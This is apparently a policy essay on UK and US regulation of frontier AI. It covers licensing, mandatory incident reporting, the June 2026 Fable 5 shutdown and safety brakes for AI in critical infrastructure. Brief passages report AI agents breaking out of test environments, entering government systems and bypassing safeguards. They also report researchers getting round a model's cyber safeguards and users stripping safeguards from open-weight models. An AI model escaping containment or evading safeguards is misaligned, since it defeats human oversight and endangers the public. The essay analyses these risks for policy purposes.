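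Half of the gaps concern what happens before release. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It has no statutory power to demand access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, too little control over training and internal use, and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. As for the other half, the UK does not require incident reporting and has no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also has weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models, inadequate liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

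The MPs thought closing these gaps might take a combination of targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

The committee also challenged the white paper's argument about growth. It cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in UK labour productivity, and argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. Recent incidents had damaged that trust. AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The department had also linked trust to adoption in 2023, but thought that strict early rules would do more harm than good. The OECD estimated how much AI could add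 to growth, but not how much of that depends on regulation, so its figure cannot settle the disagreement.

The summary of the report does not mention licences. Four of the missing powers would still give the authority much of the control that licensing would: access to the model, evidence of safety, an independent check and the ability to stop deployment. The main difference is that a licensed developer needs the authority's agreement before releasing a model, whereas under a power to stop deployment the developer can go ahead unless the authority intervenes.

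The table compares Smith's main requests with the law in early December 2026 and with the gaps that the committee wants to close.

| Microsoft's request | UK law now | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators apply existing law to AI applications | They do, but no single body coordinates them | A strategy for how existing, proposed and new laws fit together |
| Safety requirements and licences for highly capable models | No licence and no duty to give AISI access; testing is voluntary | Statutory access, independent verification, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment |
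| Licensed AI datacentres | No AI licence; the cyber bill would apply security rules to datacentres | Controls on training, internal use and containment; the summary does not mention datacentre licences |
| Safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure | No specific duty; ministers are considering rules on loss of control | A general duty on developers to prevent harm; the summary does not mention brakes |
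| A steady flow of safety information from developers to a regulator | No general duty on developers to report AI incidents | Compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers |

### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's reply

Eleven days after the committee reported, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They were unsure whether it could lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for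 global action* (2026) quoted their statement that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". The directors added that there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

This weakens Sunak's argument for waiting. He wanted government to understand the models before it wrote laws for them, and he created AISI to provide that understanding. Three years later, its directors still could not say how far the technology would go, but they thought the danger serious enough to warn the Prime Minister. If understanding keeps falling behind the models, a government that waits to understand them may never legislate.

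Burnham replied the next day, 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI and set out four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good, which for Burnham included keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

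Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the principles echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would cooperate. He complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed.

The first three principles are close to the brakes, incident reporting and outside evaluation that Smith had asked for in October. But Burnham offered them as the start of an international negotiation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of major economies that the UK will chair in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

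The only legislation in his announcement was the cyber bill, which Parliament had not yet passed. It would bring datacentres under the security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The one amendment he announced would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services, and did not deal with loss of control.

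## Would licences and brakes work, and who would gain?

Burnham's plans include neither a licence for frontier models nor a duty to fit brakes. Critics have argued since 2023 that licensing would entrench the companies asking for it and that no government could enforce it. Brakes raise more practical doubts about whether anyone could apply one in time and what would keep the service running afterwards.

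### Would licensing protect incumbents?

Microsoft would gain from its own proposal in at least two ways. It rents out datacentre capacity, so a law confining frontier models to licensed datacentres would send developers to Microsoft and a few rivals. Unlike a start-up, it also has hundreds of staff working on responsible AI who could handle a licence application.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, about two weeks after Smith presented his plan. If only a handful of companies could build the most advanced models, they argued, thousands of applications would depend on the same few models. A security flaw in one model would expose every application built on it, and many employers using the same model could reject the same job applicant. They thought the lobbying for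 licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. If the lobbying succeeded, the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also warned of regulatory capture in 2024.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) draw on industries that already require licences or similar approvals. They cite one study's estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to the American market is $1.141 billion, and another study's finding that new types of medical device faced meaningful competition only from established firms. They expect heavy licensing duties to be similarly hard on small AI developers. The drug figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it covers all research and development,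 not just the cost of getting approval.

Supporters of licensing concede much of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues, who included OpenAI researchers, accept that licences could centralise power in the companies that hold them, and that regulators who depend on those companies for expertise may drift towards the industry's view. They would give government the power to stop abuses of market dominance and have it support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI. Smith's five points include wider access for academics and charities, but no similar power to stop abuses of dominance.

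The better reply is that the scheme would cover very few models. A ten-person company that builds a legal research tool on GPT-4 would not need a model licence, and it could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. This reply holds only as long as the threshold stays above what small firms can build. Guha and colleagues doubt that it would, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power. Smaller firms would gradually come to need licences unless the regulator raised the threshold, which would exempt models as capable as those it used to license. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, which names Smith among the supporters of licensing, makes the opposite complaint, that a licence applying only above a certain scale is especially inadequate as oversight.

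A recent American example shows how companies can end up shaping the rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported that Anthropic was working with the US government on a common way to judge how serious a breach of a model's safeguards is. The first partners Anthropic named were Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They know the subject, but they also sell products that the standard would affect. Britain is better placed than most countries because AISI employs its own testers and would not have to rely on the companies' claims about what a model can do.

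Microsoft's commercial interest therefore seems a good reason to keep the company away from drafting the threshold, but not to reject the scheme, since it has no bearing on whether the models are dangerous. A more serious question is whether a lighter scheme would do the same job. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends compulsory incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight. With these, government could learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically increasing its own capacity. The brief also warns that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing ones, which was the UK government's objection in 2023.

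### Could Britain enforce a licence?

A licensing authority would need a standard for models to meet, and Guha and colleagues think examiners would struggle to set one without knowing what customers will use a model for. Developers also update their models often, and the authority would have to decide which updates need a new licence. American drug regulators had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, so AI can clearly be licensed when its use is known. The regulators are also exploring approvals that cover limited future updates. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would fit frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the risks are so uncertain.

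Kapoor and Narayanan argued that monitoring datacentres for large training runs would become less effective against developers who ignore the law as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. In 2023 they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could have been trained for under $1 million on 384 GPUs in two months. They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

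This objection and the first one can both be partly true, even though a licence that developers can easily evade seems unlikely to help incumbents dominate the market. A company with investors and corporate customers has to obey the law, while a criminal group or a developer in an uncooperative country does not. Honest small firms would then bear the cost of licensing, and the public would still not be fully protected.

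Falcon was well behind GPT-4, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of reaching the frontier, and datacentre checks could still catch the largest training runs. The bigger problem for Britain is that most leading developers are American or Chinese and train their models abroad. A British authority could control what they sell to British customers and what runs in British datacentres. Smith's datacentre licences would give a government most control over training, but a British authority could not inspect a training run in Iowa. Britain would need the US to run a similar scheme or share its results.

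Licensing is even harder to enforce for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, a British company can run the model on its own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Requiring safeguards as a licence condition would also work poorly for these models because, as Kahn notes, users can remove them. A financial regulator could still forbid banks to use an unlicensed model, and most banks would comply, but the people the scheme most needs to stop would not.

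The best open models are Chinese, and Kahn reported in July 2026 that many more American businesses were talking about using open models. He gave no figures, and mentioned damage to a company's reputation and a possible US ban on Chinese models as deterrents. Fortune reported the same month that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had turned to a Chinese one during a cyberattack because the guardrails on American models hindered its defence.

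How long a licence would delay the spread of a dangerous ability depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. One cybersecurity firm said that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Kahn was sceptical, because GLM-5.2 could find many of the same software flaws but, unlike Mythos, had not been shown to turn them into working attacks on its own. He still expected some open model to do so, probably within months. If he is right, a licence that covered only closed models would delay the spread by less than the "few years" that Kapoor and Narayanan allowed.

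They have since made a broader argument with Rishi Bommasani, one of Guha's co-authors. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that do not depend on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, society's ability to withstand the harm. A government could follow this advice and still license the most powerful models, but relying on the licence alone would be unwise.

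### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market without a licensing law. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which companies would share their most advanced models with the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

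The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got round safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort, after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

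Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. Kahn called this "essentially a licensing regime" and said officials denied having one while seeming to make up the rules as they went.

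Smith broadly agreed. In July he told Nolan that the government was right to act on what it saw as an urgent cybersecurity risk, but had found that export control was its only tool. He said frontier models need assessment before release, and that "without rules, businesses can't plan". He wanted light regulation, but enough to do what was necessary. He also acknowledged a commercial interest, saying that foreign customers will not buy American AI unless they are confident that the supply will continue.

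The episode refutes the strongest version of the enforcement objection, because it shows that a government can withdraw a closed model within hours if the developer is in its jurisdiction and runs the model itself. It gives less support to licensing, because Fable 5 had already been through much of what a licence would require. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before release, and that none found a method that worked universally. An authority relying on those tests might well have granted the licence. The alarm came after release, when the useful parts of Smith's scheme would have been the continuing duties and the rules for revoking permission, and Parliament or Congress could enact both without requiring a licence first.

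Several later proposals take this approach. The Atlantic Council's article recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a right of appeal and a written finding of broad, continuing harm, which would go to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewal. A standards body would evaluate the models, and the export-control office could act only on that body's findings. Anthropic says government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thought the shutdown strengthened the case for Congress to pass a law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a carefully drafted US licensing law could avoid the main legal challenges, provided it defines when a developer acquires a legal interest in its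 model that the government cannot remove without due process.

According to Nolan, a British politician complained that the order had suddenly deprived hospitals and researchers of important tools. A British licence would not have kept Fable 5 available. Fortune reported on 10 July that a British agency had found that OpenAI's latest model probably had similar cyber vulnerabilities to Fable 5. The UK had the expertise to detect the problem but no statutory power to halt the release.

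The shutdown may also have made future enforcement harder. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries now had to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones, largely Chinese, that were slightly behind. Every customer who takes the second option becomes harder to regulate through an American order or a British licence. Predictable rules would reduce the incentive to leave American models, which is the best argument for Smith's position to emerge from the shutdown.

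### Would a safety brake work?

A brake helps only if something triggers it before the damage occurs. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in infrastructure can handle the kinds of uncertainty it has statistics for, but struggles with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. A brake that relied on the same AI to recognise trouble would be least reliable during those failures. A separate program could enforce fixed limits on, say, voltage or water pressure, but it would miss any failure that nobody had thought to set a limit for.

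Operators may also lack the monitoring tools to see what is going wrong. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to the systems that run their plants. Lee heads Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, so he has an interest in saying so. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, reach a similar conclusion about American infrastructure after a year of research for the Carnegie Endowment. They compare the adoption of AI to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which has left utilities struggling with cyber threats ever since. They want operators to build in safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. Their recommendation supports Smith's view that brakes belong in the original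 design.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse a decision. Price (2026) argues in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that if employers assume automation is permanent and stop training people, there may be too few left who can do essential work. A water company could then have a working brake but nobody able to run the pumps after using it. The regular tests that Smith proposes would therefore have to include running the service without the AI for long enough to show that staff still can. The company would have to pay to maintain skills it rarely uses, which would reduce the savings that made AI attractive.

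The Fable 5 shutdown gives some idea of the effects of a sudden stop, although the British complaints were about losing access to a tool, not about AI that controlled equipment. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a forced shutdown because it could disrupt their daily work. How much disruption a brake causes depends on where it is applied. If the grid company's own brake disconnects its AI, its engineers have one problem to deal with. If a developer or a government withdraws the underlying model, every hospital, bank and utility using it has to switch to a backup on the same day. Smith's second layer, the datacentre operator's brake, would therefore need to isolate a single system without stopping the model for everyone else. He has called for both brakes and continuity of supply, which are compatible only if customers keep a working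 alternative.

The EU has gone some way towards requiring brakes. Under its 2024 AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, enable a system's human overseers to stop it in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. Stopping safely is the difficult part for a power grid, so a British law would need to require a fallback as well as an off switch, and specify what takes over, how quickly, and for how long it can cope.

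Sharma and Pursiainen would vary the degree of human control from the start. They describe four modes of oversight and match them to sectors according to the task's complexity, its risk and how bad a failure would be. This is more flexible than Smith's single class of high-risk systems, all of which need brakes. Kapoor and others (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, go further and would not let AI control critical systems autonomously at all. They expect it to remain too prone to rare errors for such work until at least 2029. Their rule would avoid most of the difficulty of stopping an AI safely, because people would never have handed over control. In the grid example, though, engineers would have to approve the minute-by-minute instructions that the company had bought the system to send by itself.
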